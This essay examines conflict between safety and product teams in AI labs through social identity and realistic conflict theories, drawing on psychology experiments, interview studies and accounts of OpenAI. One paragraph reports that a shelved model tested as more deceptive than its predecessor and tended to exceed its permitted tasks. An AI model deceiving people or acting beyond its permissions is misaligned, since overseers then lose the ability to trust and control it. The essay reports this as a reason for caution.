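# Organisational identity and conflict between safety and product teams in AI labs

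## Safety teams, product teams and the basic ideas of social identity research

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, employ some people to find and limit the models' dangers and others to turn the models into products. The two groups depend on the same systems and sometimes clash over them. One explanation comes from social identity research, a branch of social psychology that studies how belonging to groups shapes the way people see themselves and treat others. On this account, the clashes arise partly from whom each employee counts as "us". A simpler explanation is that the two teams have different jobs and deadlines, so anyone who prefers the identity account has to show what it adds.

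### What the teams do and where they meet

A safety team's main task is to find, measure or reduce harm from a company's AI systems. A product team's main task is to build, ship and grow products that run on the company's models, such as ChatGPT at OpenAI or the Claude app at Anthropic. The safety label covers jobs that have little in common. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, often with future, more capable models in mind. Evaluators test what a model can do, for instance whether it could help someone break into a computer network. Safeguards staff build the filters and monitoring that catch misuse after release, and responsible-AI staff work on harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Safeguards engineers probably talk to product managers every day, while alignment researchers may go weeks without meeting one.

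OpenAI has divided its safety work in more than one way. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) lists one team for the safe deployment of models, one for aligning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and one for assessing the dangers of foundation models (the general-purpose models that products are built on). A company spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) instead grouped the specialists by type of danger: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta use other names and divide the work differently, but all of them have published frameworks that tie decisions about a model to tests for dangerous capabilities, so at each company some people must run the tests while others wait for the results.

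Research teams, which design and train the models, often fall between safety and product. At OpenAI the safety teams report to a vice president of research and safety, and TNW describes the work of the outgoing head of safety systems as a mixture of model alignment, reward systems that score a model's behaviour against rules during training, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Somebody who designs such a reward system is doing both safety work and research. Dividing a lab into two camps is therefore a simplification, and an awkward one for an identity account, which depends on where staff themselves see the boundaries between groups. They might separate safety from everyone else, or the people who study models from the people who sell them.

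The teams have to deal with each other at four points in particular:

- **Launch reviews.** Safety staff report what their tests found, and somebody decides whether to ship, add safeguards or wait.
- **Computing power.** Alignment experiments and evaluations run on the same scarce chips that train new models and serve paying customers.
- **Access to models.** Evaluators need a version close to the final one, early enough to test it properly. A late change can make their results stale.
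- **Staff time.** A fix that safety staff propose may need product engineers to build it, and a launch can pull safety researchers off longer projects.

Speed intensifies all four. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the demands on safety keep growing as the company trains models faster and release cycles shrink, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

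### The minimal group experiments

None of this involves identity yet. The case for considering identity rests largely on some odd experiments that Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, ran with colleagues around 1970. Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes for people to favour their own group. According to *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact* (Otten, 2016), the plan was to start with groups that had almost no distinguishing features and add features one at a time until discrimination appeared. The researchers found discrimination at the first step, before they had added any.

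The participants were schoolboys from one school, 64 of them in the first experiment according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. They estimated how many dots they had seen on a screen or, in another version, chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each boy his group and said it was based on his answers, though they had assigned him at random. Each boy then filled in a booklet, dividing money between two other boys whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never award money to himself. The groups had no history and their members never met as members, so old grudges or clashing interests could not explain his choices.

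The booklets offered fixed pairs of amounts, so the experimenters could infer a boy's aim from his choices. In Otten's example, one option awards 12 points to a member of one's own group and 11 to a member of the other, while another awards 11 and 9. The first is better for one's own group and for everyone together (23 points against 20). The second is better only in widening the lead from one point to two, so anyone who picks it gives up a point of their own group's money to be further ahead.

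In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel, Billig and colleagues found that the boys favoured their own group. Fairness also strongly influenced the boys' choices, though people who retell the study tend to leave that out. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979), Tajfel and Turner wrote that participants cared more about maximising the difference between the groups than about maximising their own group's profit. Otten, more cautiously, says this happened in "some instances". In 1973, Billig and Tajfel found the same favouritism when they told participants that the grouping was random.

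Critics suspected that the boys were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, since telling people about two groups and giving them money to divide more or less reveals what the study is about. Tajfel and Turner answered that only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that even this minority did not always act on it. They also asked why a hint should trigger competition so much more easily than cooperation. This is a decent reply, but participants may still have brought in a habit of competing from outside the experiment. Another objection is that people may favour their own group out of self-interest, because they expect its members to favour them back.

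In a more recent challenge, Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey removed the groups altogether. In the seven experiments of *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, more than 1,400 people assigned money to one other person, knowing only whether that person had made the same estimate, liked the same painting or got the same result from a coin toss. They gave 43.1% more when the other person matched them. University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) presents this as running counter to social identity theory, and it does undercut the inference from unequal division to group identity. But Tajfel and Turner report that in the 1973 study an openly random group label influenced people more than similarity without a label did, so both similarity and group labels may well matter. Safety and product staff in AI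 labs differ in training, daily work and opinions, and they could treat each other unequally for those reasons alone, so a safety researcher backing other safety researchers is weak evidence of team identity.

The basic finding of favouritism is well supported. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 20-country study that found it in every country, though its strength varied. It also summarises a meta-analysis (a pooled review of earlier studies) by Pechar and Kranton, in which the bias was stronger when people believed they had chosen their group or shared a common fate with it. Both conditions plausibly hold for a safety team, since most members applied to join and a reorganisation can help or harm them as a group.

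Participants in Tajfel's experiments gave their own group a bit more, which is mild and falls well short of intergroup conflict. In the sense relevant to the labs, such conflict means that one group perceives another as obstructing or harming something it cares about, and nobody in the experiments was obstructing anybody. Otten adds that the bias largely disappears when participants hand out punishments instead of rewards, although the 1971 study also reported favouritism in penalties and later results are mixed.

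### Social identity theory and self-categorisation theory

Tajfel and John Turner, then his graduate student, developed social identity theory to explain why people favour their own group even when the group is meaningless. A person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from the groups they see themselves as belonging to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want to think well of their groups. They can judge a group only by comparing it with other groups, and so they look for comparisons that favour their own.

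Tajfel and Turner expected this only under three conditions. Members must see the group as part of who they are, not merely be assigned to it on an organisation chart. There must be something worth comparing, and the other group must be a relevant rival. In one study by Turner, arts students who believed that verbal intelligence mattered to them rated their own group's work with more bias than science students who did not. By the same reasoning, a safety team would be more likely to compare itself with a nearby product team than with the payroll department, and to do so on something it values, such as rigour.

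Members of a lower-status group can respond in several ways, according to Hornsey (2008) in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*. They can leave, compare themselves with a weaker group, decide that some other quality is what counts, or try to overturn the ranking. Their response depends largely on whether they can move between groups and whether the ranking seems stable and legitimate. Low standing does not by itself produce hostility, and Tajfel and Turner thought that a losing group may even accept its place if it regards the terms of the contest as fair.

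Tajfel and Turner meant social identity theory to supplement the older idea that groups fight because their interests conflict, and they acknowledged that in real life, rivalries over status and resources mostly occur together. The older idea alone may explain disputes over deadlines and authority in a lab.

After Tajfel's death in 1982, Turner and others developed self-categorisation theory, which deals with a question the first theory had left vague: which of a person's many groups matters at a given moment. Hornsey describes three levels at which people can define themselves: as a human being, as a member of a group, or as an individual. The group level can be divided further, for example into a company and the teams within it. People define themselves by a category when it comes readily to mind and when it fits. A category fits when the differences between categories look large compared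 with the differences within them, and when people behave as one would expect of their group.

If every safety researcher at a launch meeting argues for delay and every product manager argues for shipping, the disagreement follows team lines exactly, and a researcher in the room is likely to think and speak as a member of the safety team. When the same researcher reads a news story about a rival company an hour later, "we" may mean the whole firm. Turner called the shift from "I" to "we" depersonalisation. The term means only that people see themselves and their colleagues as interchangeable examples of the group, and take the group's typical views as a guide to their own.

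The theory assumes that as one level of identity becomes more prominent, the others become less so, which matters a good deal for any attempt to reduce conflict between teams. Taken strictly, this means a researcher cannot think as a safety person and as a company person at the same time. The assumption allows for dual identity, which means strong identification with both the team and the organisation, because a person can hold two lasting attachments while attending to one at a time.

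### Organisational identity and organisational identification

Writers often confuse organisational identity with organisational identification. In 1985, Stuart Albert and David Whetten defined organisational identity as what members consider central, enduring and distinctive about their organisation. *Organizational Identity and Organizational Identification* (He and Brown, 2013) points out that Albert and Whetten never said how to decide what counts as central, and that they allowed for organisations with several identities, even contradictory ones. Albert and Whetten also recognised that a claim about "who we are" is often a political act.

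Organisational identification is the degree to which a person's sense of self includes membership of the whole organisation. Ashforth and Mael's *Social identity theory and the organization* (1989) brought it into management research as a special case of social identification, which the paper defined as a "perception of oneness" with a group. People who agree on an organisation's identity can differ in how strongly they identify with it. For example, two employees may agree entirely that their company is a research lab with a safety mission, but only one of them may feel personally insulted when a newspaper criticises it.

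The reverse case is more interesting for AI labs. Suppose a safety researcher and a product manager both identify strongly with the company, but the researcher thinks its purpose is to make AI safe and the manager thinks it is to make useful AI available to everyone. Each could see the other as betraying the company, and their strong identification with it would make the quarrel worse. People who give advice on building loyalty to a company often assume, without saying so, that employees agree on what the company is for.

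Subgroup identification is how far a person's sense of self includes membership of a team or profession inside the organisation. In *Back to the Future* (2024), looking back after 35 years, Ashforth and Mael wrote that they would now give less space to the organisation and more to other targets of identification, because these often matter even more. Shared organisational identity means that members of different teams see one another as fellow members of one company. Employees could love the company and still not see one another this way.

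### Three kinds of disagreement

In the 1990s, the management scholar Karen Jehn distinguished between conflict over the task, conflict over the process and personal conflict, a division that later researchers widely adopted. All three can arise in a single launch. Teams have a task conflict when they disagree about whether the test results make a model too dangerous to release. They have a process conflict when they disagree about how many days the evaluators get or who signs off. The conflict is personal when the evaluator thinks the product manager is reckless and the product manager thinks the evaluator is self-important.

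Companies often pay evaluators to disagree with product teams about the task when they see a problem. Disputes about the task, about who decides, or between individuals can all become intergroup conflict once people see an obstacle as something the other team is doing to theirs. They can also occur without intergroup conflict, as when two people on different teams just dislike each other. A safety researcher who complains that "product overruled us" might mean that they lost an argument about evidence, had no say in the decision, or were not treated with respect, and each problem needs a different remedy.

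No published study appears to have measured team identification, perceived unfairness and conflict together inside an AI lab. The evidence consists of experiments and surveys from other settings, and reports by staff and journalists about the companies. Any link between the two is an inference. According to the identity account, staff who believe their team gets less than its due in resources, respect or influence over decisions come to identify more strongly with that team. The more strongly they identify with it, the more they see the other team as obstructing or harming something they care about. Also in this account, a shared identity as members of one company weakens that effect. Researchers tested one version of the account on 466 university staff.

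## Conflicts of interest that need no group identity

According to realistic conflict theory, an older explanation of hostility between groups, groups turn hostile when one group's gain is the other's loss, and become friendlier when they need each other to get something they both want. If that is right, a product manager whose bonus depends on an October launch will clash with an evaluator whose job is to find reasons against it, even if neither feels any loyalty to a team.

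### Robbers Cave

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from a summer camp that Muzafer Sherif, a social psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, ran with colleagues in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park. They picked 22 boys of about eleven who had never met, and brought them to the park in two separate groups. For the first week or so the groups lived apart. The boys in each group hiked, swam and cooked together, and the groups named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers.

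The researchers then announced a tournament, with medals and pocketknives for the winning group and nothing for the losers. Within days the boys were burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. Shared meals and film nights didn't help, and some meals turned into food fights. Relations improved only after the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a breakdown in the camp's water supply and a truck that wouldn't start.

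Sherif let the groups form before they competed, so he could not show that competition alone would have been enough to cause the conflict. Some boys were already talking about keeping the others off "our" ball field before the tournament began. At an earlier camp in 1953, which the psychologist Gina Perry describes in *The Lost Boys*, the boys made friends before the staff split them up. They refused to turn on each other, and Sherif abandoned the experiment. So a contest for a prize does not reliably make enemies of people who already like each other.

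Sherif also expected competition to strengthen loyalty inside each group. Both theories therefore predict strong team loyalty during a dispute, so observing it in an AI lab doesn't favour either one. They differ on whether the loyalty or the conflict comes first.

### What the teams compete for

Safety and product staff often own shares in the same company, and both lose if a model causes a disaster, but their jobs expose them to different parts of the risk. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of a fault that would cost the company $50 million, and a two-week delay would cost $2 million and let engineers fix it. The company should wait, because the delay avoids an expected loss of $5 million. But the product manager is certain to miss a quarterly target if the launch slips, and will most likely never hear of the fault if it goes ahead. The evaluator has no launch target and would look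 incompetent if the fault came out. Because these incentives come with the job, each would probably argue the other's position if they swapped roles.

The closest evidence on how such disputes go comes from *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), a study based on interviews with 26 people who work on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviews took place in the United States between February and July 2023. Five of the eight companies mainly served businesses, and the other three ran social media platforms. Most interviewees were engineers, product managers or researchers, and all did applied work, because the study excluded researchers who had nothing to do with products.

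One applied scientist joined a high-priority project three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so formal review evidently let staff raise concerns but did not give them a veto. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a position paper on the control of advanced AI, makes the same distinction and asks every organisation to name who can stop a system, rather than just recommend a stop or request a delay. It compares this with a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. A veto would not remove the conflict of interest, but product staff would more often be the ones to lose out.

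Safety findings sometimes stop a major release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Rai does not report who made the decision. Safety staff may have had the power to block the model, or executives may have agreed with them.

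Ahlawat and colleagues also found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a bias requires very little of the product team, whereas fixing it can take time or mean dropping a feature. The same two teams could therefore cooperate on measurement and fight over fixes, as one would expect if conflict depends on interests.

Serious faults are more expensive to fix when testing starts only after the software is built. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) or worked closely with it. Five were university researchers, and more than half of the 17 had under a year's experience. Eleven described testing that started this late. One tester's team found a way to pause the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system. Leaders were furious and ordered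 the team to stop its attacks. Another tester's boss hinted, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the defending team ought to win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

In both cases the pressure came from managers protecting a schedule, not from the rival team. That looks more like a dispute over deadlines than hostility between groups. But an engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides, which sounds like "us" and "them".

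**Competition for staff, time and computing power.** *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of research on responsible-AI work in companies, covering 161 studies of industry practitioners. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to fit their evaluations into timelines and budgets that model developers or product teams had set, and leaders frequently pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

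Drawing on two of the studies in the review, Deng and colleagues report that middle and senior managers who work on responsible AI often direct new hires to product and model development. If these managers were acting mainly out of group loyalty, they would direct new hires to responsible AI instead. They seem to be responding to what the company rewards. Start-ups also find it harder than large companies to support responsible-AI work, because they are worried about survival. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees made a similar point about computing power, saying that market leaders can devote chips and staff to security, while firms that are catching up concentrate on their users.

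Interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams set goals for periods of two weeks to three months, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. Work outside the product team's goals tended to be postponed from one period to the next. One engineer wanted to promote better local community content but met resistance because the project would not improve the product team's main metrics. Another interviewee said that an ethical argument cannot compete with a promise to deliver a fifth of the main target by the end of the quarter.

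Ethics staff adapted by presenting their work as legal compliance or product quality. This often worked, and one interviewee said that a single lawyer citing a regulation could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Product teams were more cooperative during elections and public scandals, when the company had more to lose. Some teams that had been willing to help stopped when money was tight. These shifts are probably the best evidence in the interviews for the interest explanation, because the incentives to cooperate changed while team membership presumably did not change with them.

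This evidence is not decisive, because the identity account could also explain cooperation during a crisis fairly well. Which group people think of as "we" depends on the situation, and a public scandal could make everyone think of themselves as members of a company under attack. The identity account is worse at explaining why a lawyer's memo has the same effect.

**Who sees the model before release.** Product staff lose time explaining a system to outsiders and gain little from it. One interviewee's team never got access to a version that matched what customers would use, so it could audit the product properly only by writing scripts to scrape data from it. A manager on another team said that product groups sometimes kept release dates secret. People do hide things from rivals, but Ahlawat and colleagues also found that many companies documented their models poorly for everybody, so rivalry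 does not explain all of the missing information.

### Turf wars and the limits of the interviews

Seven of the 26 interviewees described what Ahlawat and colleagues call turf wars. In one, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product, and the product team refused because it considered the feature exciting and easy to sell. After ordinary bargaining, the product team kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Other product staff resented ethics colleagues for telling them "what's right on our platform", and sometimes made their own decisions about ethics without consulting anyone. The word "our" may reflect a group identity, or just the pride of people who built the platform and think they understand it best.

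Many ethics staff thought their job was to supply good information and that product managers should decide. They did not see themselves as a rival camp. The scientist who had heard that the findings didn't matter was frustrated when product teams traded ethics for speed, but still thought those teams should make the final decision.

Two earlier interview studies identified other obstacles. In 2021, Rakova and colleagues blamed weak decision-making structures with no accountability and a habit of choosing projects haphazardly in reaction to events. In 2023, Ali and colleagues described launch pressure, the difficulty of quantifying ethics, and reorganisations that broke up working relationships. They also found that raising a concern could be personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds. A reorganisation can damage cooperation even between teams that don't compete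 for resources or have a strong group identity, so neither the resource theory nor the identity theory explains every failure.

Nearly all of these interviewees describe the dispute from one side. A product manager might say that the ethics team arrived late, asked for a vague change and could not estimate its benefit. Some ethics staff admitted as much, since the harms they worried about were often speculative and nobody could count the harms they had prevented.

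Most of the interviewees also worked on subjects such as fairness, misinformation and harmful content. Few if any were testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control, and there appears to be no interview study of staff who do that work at the leading labs. Those staff may have more authority than the interviewees, because their company has publicly promised to run the tests, but they may also face more pressure, because a bad result can delay the company's most valuable product.

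The evidence from the leading labs is mostly individual testimony. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI and then resigned, wrote in October 2026 that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's complaint is about pace, and a person could make it without feeling that a product team had wronged a safety team.

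### Delays and shares of computing power

If interests drive the conflict, some demands from safety staff should cause much more of it than others. In an online debate about whether safety work inside a lab is worthwhile, one participant argued that the colleagues who build more capable models hate it when a safety review delays their release. According to the participant, they mind giving up 5 percent of the computing power far less, and mind a whole team doing good work out of their way even less.

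Time is harder to replace than chips. Suppose a training run takes 100 days and chips are the only thing limiting its speed. Giving up 5 percent of them stretches the run to about 105 days, which the builders know in advance and can plan around. A three-week review at the end delays the release by 21 days, possibly while a competitor is launching. The two sides should therefore be able to make a deal that gives safety researchers a large amount of computing power and lets the builders keep their dates. On this view both sides can gain, and staff who treat every concession as a defeat for the other side will miss good trades.

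Another participant replied that if safety staff never slow a release, the company is using a fairly small share of its resources to gain a good reputation. The arrangement avoids conflict by giving up safety staff's influence over releases. Even a fixed share of resources may not be secure. The same participant pointed to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved after promising it a fifth of its computing power.

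The first participant answered that both sides do give something up in such a deal, and that it is worth having as long as the research is good. This seems right for alignment research on future models, which does not have to finish before any particular launch. The deal does not work for evaluators, because their results are useful mainly for the chance that they change a decision about the model being tested, and an evaluator who can never delay a launch can only report results. A long run of punctual launches is fine if the tests are good and models keep passing them, but it looks the same as a run in which the tests are bad or nobody acts on the results.

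If the conflict is about lost time, it should be worst for the safety staff closest to a launch, even when they use few resources, and mild for a well-funded research group that never affects the schedule. Under an explanation based on identity and unfairness, the research group should also be bitter if its members thought they were getting less than they deserved.

### One study that measured both

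Hennessy and West (1999), in *Intergroup behaviour in organizations*, tested the two theories together in a community health-care organisation. They used questionnaires to ask 112 people in 17 work groups how strongly they identified with their group and with the organisation, and how much they saw groups as competing for scarce resources.

People who identified strongly with their work group rather than with the organisation showed more favouritism towards that group, as social identity theory predicts. Staff also discriminated between groups when distributing resources, but the strong identifiers did so no more than the others. This is a problem for the theory, since Tajfel's experiments were about the division of resources. In an AI lab, the equivalent would be that identity affects how highly safety staff think of their own team, while something else drives conflicts over chips and engineers.

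One organisation with 17 groups is limited evidence for that conclusion. The study was also a survey, so it can't show whether identification produced the favouritism or the other way round. Health-care teams that share a budget differ from evaluators and product managers, because an evaluator's job is to question whether the product manager's work should be released at all.

### What would tell the explanations apart

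One way to test whether interests or identity explain the conflict is to change the incentives and leave the teams as they are. A lab could, for example, make product managers' bonuses depend partly on how a model behaves in the six months after launch. If interests explain the conflict, it should fall within a launch or two. If identity explains it, suspicion should persist and appear even where nobody gains or loses, such as in how each team rates the other's competence. Some ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that sharing performance targets with product teams had helped them get more consistent cooperation. Nobody seems to have measured hostility before and after such a change.

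Transfers between teams would also help show whether interests or group identity drive the conflict. An evaluator who moves to a product team gets new targets on the first day, but a sense of belonging takes longer to change. If the evaluator starts arguing for faster launches almost immediately, that suggests interests are the cause. This test is weaker for people who asked to move, because they may already have changed their minds.

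A better comparison would be between members of a single safety team, who have much the same deadlines, budget and authority. Researchers could ask each member before a launch how strongly they identify with the team, and afterwards how much they felt the product team had obstructed them. If the conflict comes only from the team's position in the company, strong and weak identifiers should give similar answers. If strong identifiers report more obstruction, identity is probably adding to the conflict.

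The researchers would also have to ask how dangerous each person thought the model was. Someone who believes a model could cause a catastrophe has a reason to feel attached to the safety team and a separate reason to be angry about a rushed launch. Without that question, the researchers could easily mistake a belief about the model for loyalty to a group.

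## How staff come to identify with their team more than with the company

An evaluator at an AI lab belongs to a testing team, a safety department, a company and a profession, and perhaps also to a launch group with members from several departments. *Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth et al., 2008) notes that some such memberships nest inside one another while others cut across departments. The evaluator can mean any of these groups by "we". In self-categorisation theory, which group they mean depends on a category's accessibility (how readily it comes to mind) and its fit.

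### Accessibility and fit

A group category is accessible when it comes to mind easily, either from long habit or because of what a person is trying to do at the time. Someone who has argued about AI risk for ten years will think of "safety people" as a group without prompting. A safeguards engineer who moved from the payments team last month may not think of the group until a colleague asks what "you safety people" think of the launch.

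In 1987 Turner and colleagues proposed measuring fit by dividing the average difference between a group's members and everyone else in the comparison by the average difference among the members themselves. The higher the ratio, the better the category fits. Suppose three evaluators want to delay a launch by 4, 5 and 6 weeks, and three product managers want delays of 0, 1 and 2 weeks. On average, an evaluator and a product manager differ by 4 weeks and two evaluators differ by 1.3 weeks, so the ratio for the evaluators is 3.

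At the next launch, the test results are harder to interpret. The evaluators want 0, 2 and 4 weeks, and the product managers want the same as before. The ratio drops to about 0.6, which means the evaluators now disagree with each other more than with the product managers, so it would be wrong to describe the meeting as safety against product.

The content of the disagreement matters too. If the product managers asked for the long delay and the evaluators wanted to ship at once, the ratio would still be 3, but people would probably look for another explanation, such as bad news from a customer. In 1991 Penelope Oakes, Turner and Alexander Haslam tested this by showing students a discussion among arts and science students. Viewers were most inclined to explain the speakers' opinions by field of study when the opinions split by field in the direction the viewers expected.

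The theory explains how people think in a particular meeting, but it is vaguer about how that thinking turns into lasting identification with a team. The obvious route is repetition. If launch after launch divides people along the same line, thinking as a member of the safety team becomes a habit. Team identities should then be weaker in a lab where evaluators often side with product managers against other evaluators than in one where every argument divides people by team.

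### Why the work group usually comes first

Surveys from ordinary workplaces suggest that employees tend to identify more strongly with their work group than with the organisation. Van Knippenberg and van Schie (2000), in *Foci and correlates of organizational identification*, found this in both of their samples, of 76 and 163 employees. Work-group identification also predicted job satisfaction, motivation, job involvement and intentions to quit better than organisational identification did.

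A meta-analysis by Riketta and Van Dick (2005), *Foci of attachment in organizations*, found that people are, on average, more attached to their work group than to their organisation. It combined identification with commitment, a related concept that covers loyalty and the wish to stay, so its evidence about identification alone is slightly indirect. It also found that attachment to either the work group or the organisation was most closely related to how people feel and act towards that same group or organisation.

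Greco, Porck and Walter (2022) confirmed this matching for attitudes in a much larger meta-analysis of 557 samples and 179,442 people, which added the profession as a third target of identification. Team identification tended to be the most important predictor overall, particularly of well-being. Identification had weaker effects through self-esteem than directly, which fits poorly with social identity theory's emphasis on self-esteem.

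Why would the team come first? Ashforth and colleagues offer a plain explanation: a work group is more exclusive than an organisation, more concrete, and closer to hand. People see their teammates every day, whereas "the company" may be a logo and a monthly meeting. (Small teams may have a further pull, because membership sets people apart.)

AI labs could be exceptions to the tendency of staff to identify more with their team than with the company, because they recruit people with a grand mission and their shares can make staff rich. When OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back. But the letter is poor evidence that they identified with the company, because the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) attributes the revolt partly to fear that their shares would collapse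 in value.

### Thought worlds

People who work together also come to see their work in similar ways. In a 1992 study, Deborah Dougherty compared new-product projects in large firms and found that departments were like separate "thought worlds". Technical staff, salespeople, manufacturers and planners paid attention to different uncertainties and understood the task differently. Each department's view was coherent enough to seem complete, so its members had little reason to suspect they were missing anything. Company routines tended to keep these thought worlds separate, and successful projects often broke those routines.

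Hao's account of the release of GPT-3 in 2020 resembles one of Dougherty's cases. OpenAI had created a division called Applied to sell access to the model, and everyone outside it became Research by default. Both sides appealed to safety. Applied's leaders argued that giving outsiders controlled access was the safest way to learn how the model behaved in the real world, while safety researchers thought it was dangerous to expose the model to the world before testing it enough. When staff found that GPT-3 could write code surprisingly well, product-minded employees were thrilled, but safety researchers worried about systems that might speed up their own development.

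After months of unsuccessful argument, the deadlock ended when rumours spread that Google might soon release a similar system. This supports the explanation based on interests, since the threat of a competitor settled the dispute.

A thought world is a set of assumptions, and people can share one without feeling loyal to each other. In a 1997 paper on communication between marketing and engineering, Robert Fisher, Elliot Maltz and Bernard Jaworski came closer to measuring loyalty with what they called relative functional identification, meaning how strongly a manager identifies with a function such as marketing compared with the whole firm. The usual ways of encouraging communication worked differently depending on how strongly managers identified with their function. If the same is true in AI labs, a remedy that gets evaluators who identify weakly with their team talking to product managers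 may do little for those who identify with it strongly.

### What marks out safety staff

Some safety staff identify with a group that predates their job and extends beyond their company. According to Hao's chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), many early members of what she calls OpenAI's "Safety clan" were followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, often by multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. By that reasoning, even an unlikely catastrophe deserves a great deal of attention if it could end humanity. The movement lists rogue AI among its main concerns.

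The movement also supplied recruits. Its online forums encouraged readers to take jobs at the major labs, especially those that seemed to need more watchdogs, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Donors linked to the movement helped by increasing their funding for AI safety research to more than $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, over double the average of the previous seven years. People who join a company to watch over it already see themselves as watchdogs before their first day, and that role defines their relationship with the employer. Ashforth and colleagues report that many US Army recruits also arrived with a strong sense of identification, but they identified with the Army itself, whereas a watchdog may identify mainly with other watchdogs.

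Vocabulary no longer reliably shows whether someone identifies with a safety team or a product team. The safety community had its own terms, such as "timelines" for how soon someone expects very capable AI and "p(doom)" for the probability that it ends in catastrophe. But as Hao notes, the influx of safety people spread these words through the industry, and the safety term "hardware overhang" appeared in OpenAI's 2021 research road map.

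Different time horizons reliably separate people because they come with the job. A product manager, for example, has quarterly targets. Training probably separates them too, since evaluators learn to look for rare failures and product managers learn to look at what most users do. Seating can matter as much as either. In the 1970s Thomas Allen found that engineers communicated far less with colleagues who were even a few dozen metres away. If the safety team has its own floor, its members will mostly hear each other's version of events.

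Social ties outside the office can also shape whom staff identify with. According to Hao's *Gods and Demons*, effective altruists in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived, partied and dated among themselves. Hao is a harsh critic of the movement and calls its fervour cultlike, so she may exaggerate how closed it was. She also reports that many people dropped the label after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ruined one of the movement's biggest donors, though the friendships and values survived. For someone in such a circle, the opinion of a friend at a rival lab could easily count for more than that of a product manager at their own company.

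Outsiders can also make a category accessible. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* describes a dinner shortly before Altman's firing. Thiel, an investor, told Altman that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". Altman dismissed the idea that "AI safety people" might take over. Thiel's "half" is a jibe rather than an estimate, but the exchange shows that people near the top of the industry already talked about safety staff as a bloc. Employees who hear themselves described as a bloc have a reason to see themselves as one, even if they were never involved in effective altruism.

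### OpenAI's three clans

In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao divides OpenAI before ChatGPT into three clans. Exploratory researchers wanted to extend what the models could do. Safety researchers, whom Hao associates especially with Dario and Daniela Amodei, wanted to move cautiously and concentrate on extreme risks. The start-up clan wanted products and momentum. Altman said publicly that the company needed all three and could combine them. By Hao's account, the clans fought increasingly over computing power, strategic influence and trust, until the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic.

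Conflicting interests could explain those fights, so the fights alone don't show that the clans were psychological groups. Their work didn't separate them cleanly either, since several things that made OpenAI commercially successful, including code generation and training models on human feedback, had begun as safety projects. Perhaps the best sign of a real group boundary is that people still drew one between colleagues who had worked on much the same technology.

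After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI hired hundreds of people, many with backgrounds in product, sales and marketing. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, contrasts them with earlier employees, who came from AI research or safety communities and had joined a non-commercial lab. She suggests that some of OpenAI's troubles came from a clash between the two groups' cultures.

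Accessibility and fit give a more exact reason to expect conflict when a company hires safety researchers early, from research backgrounds, and product managers later, from other technology firms. Team, profession and length of service then tend to line up, an alignment that management researchers call a faultline. Each further difference between the same two groups makes "us" and "them" fit better and leaves fewer colleagues who share something with both sides. A product manager who had been there since 2017, or a safety researcher who came from sales, would do more to reduce the division than another all-hands meeting.

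Hao also describes a wider split between "Doomers", who wanted to slow AI down or at least limit its use, and "Boomers", who thought it a moral duty to go faster. But she points out that both camps treated human-level AI as close to inevitable and thought people like themselves should control it. Someone who doubts that such AI is coming at all would see Doomers and Boomers as one group, but they see each other as opposites because they rarely compare themselves with anyone else.

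### The split between AI ethics and AI safety

The safety side is itself divided. "AI ethics" usually refers to work on present harms such as bias and unaccountable decisions, and "AI safety" to work on keeping powerful systems under control. A lab may put both kinds of specialist in the same department.

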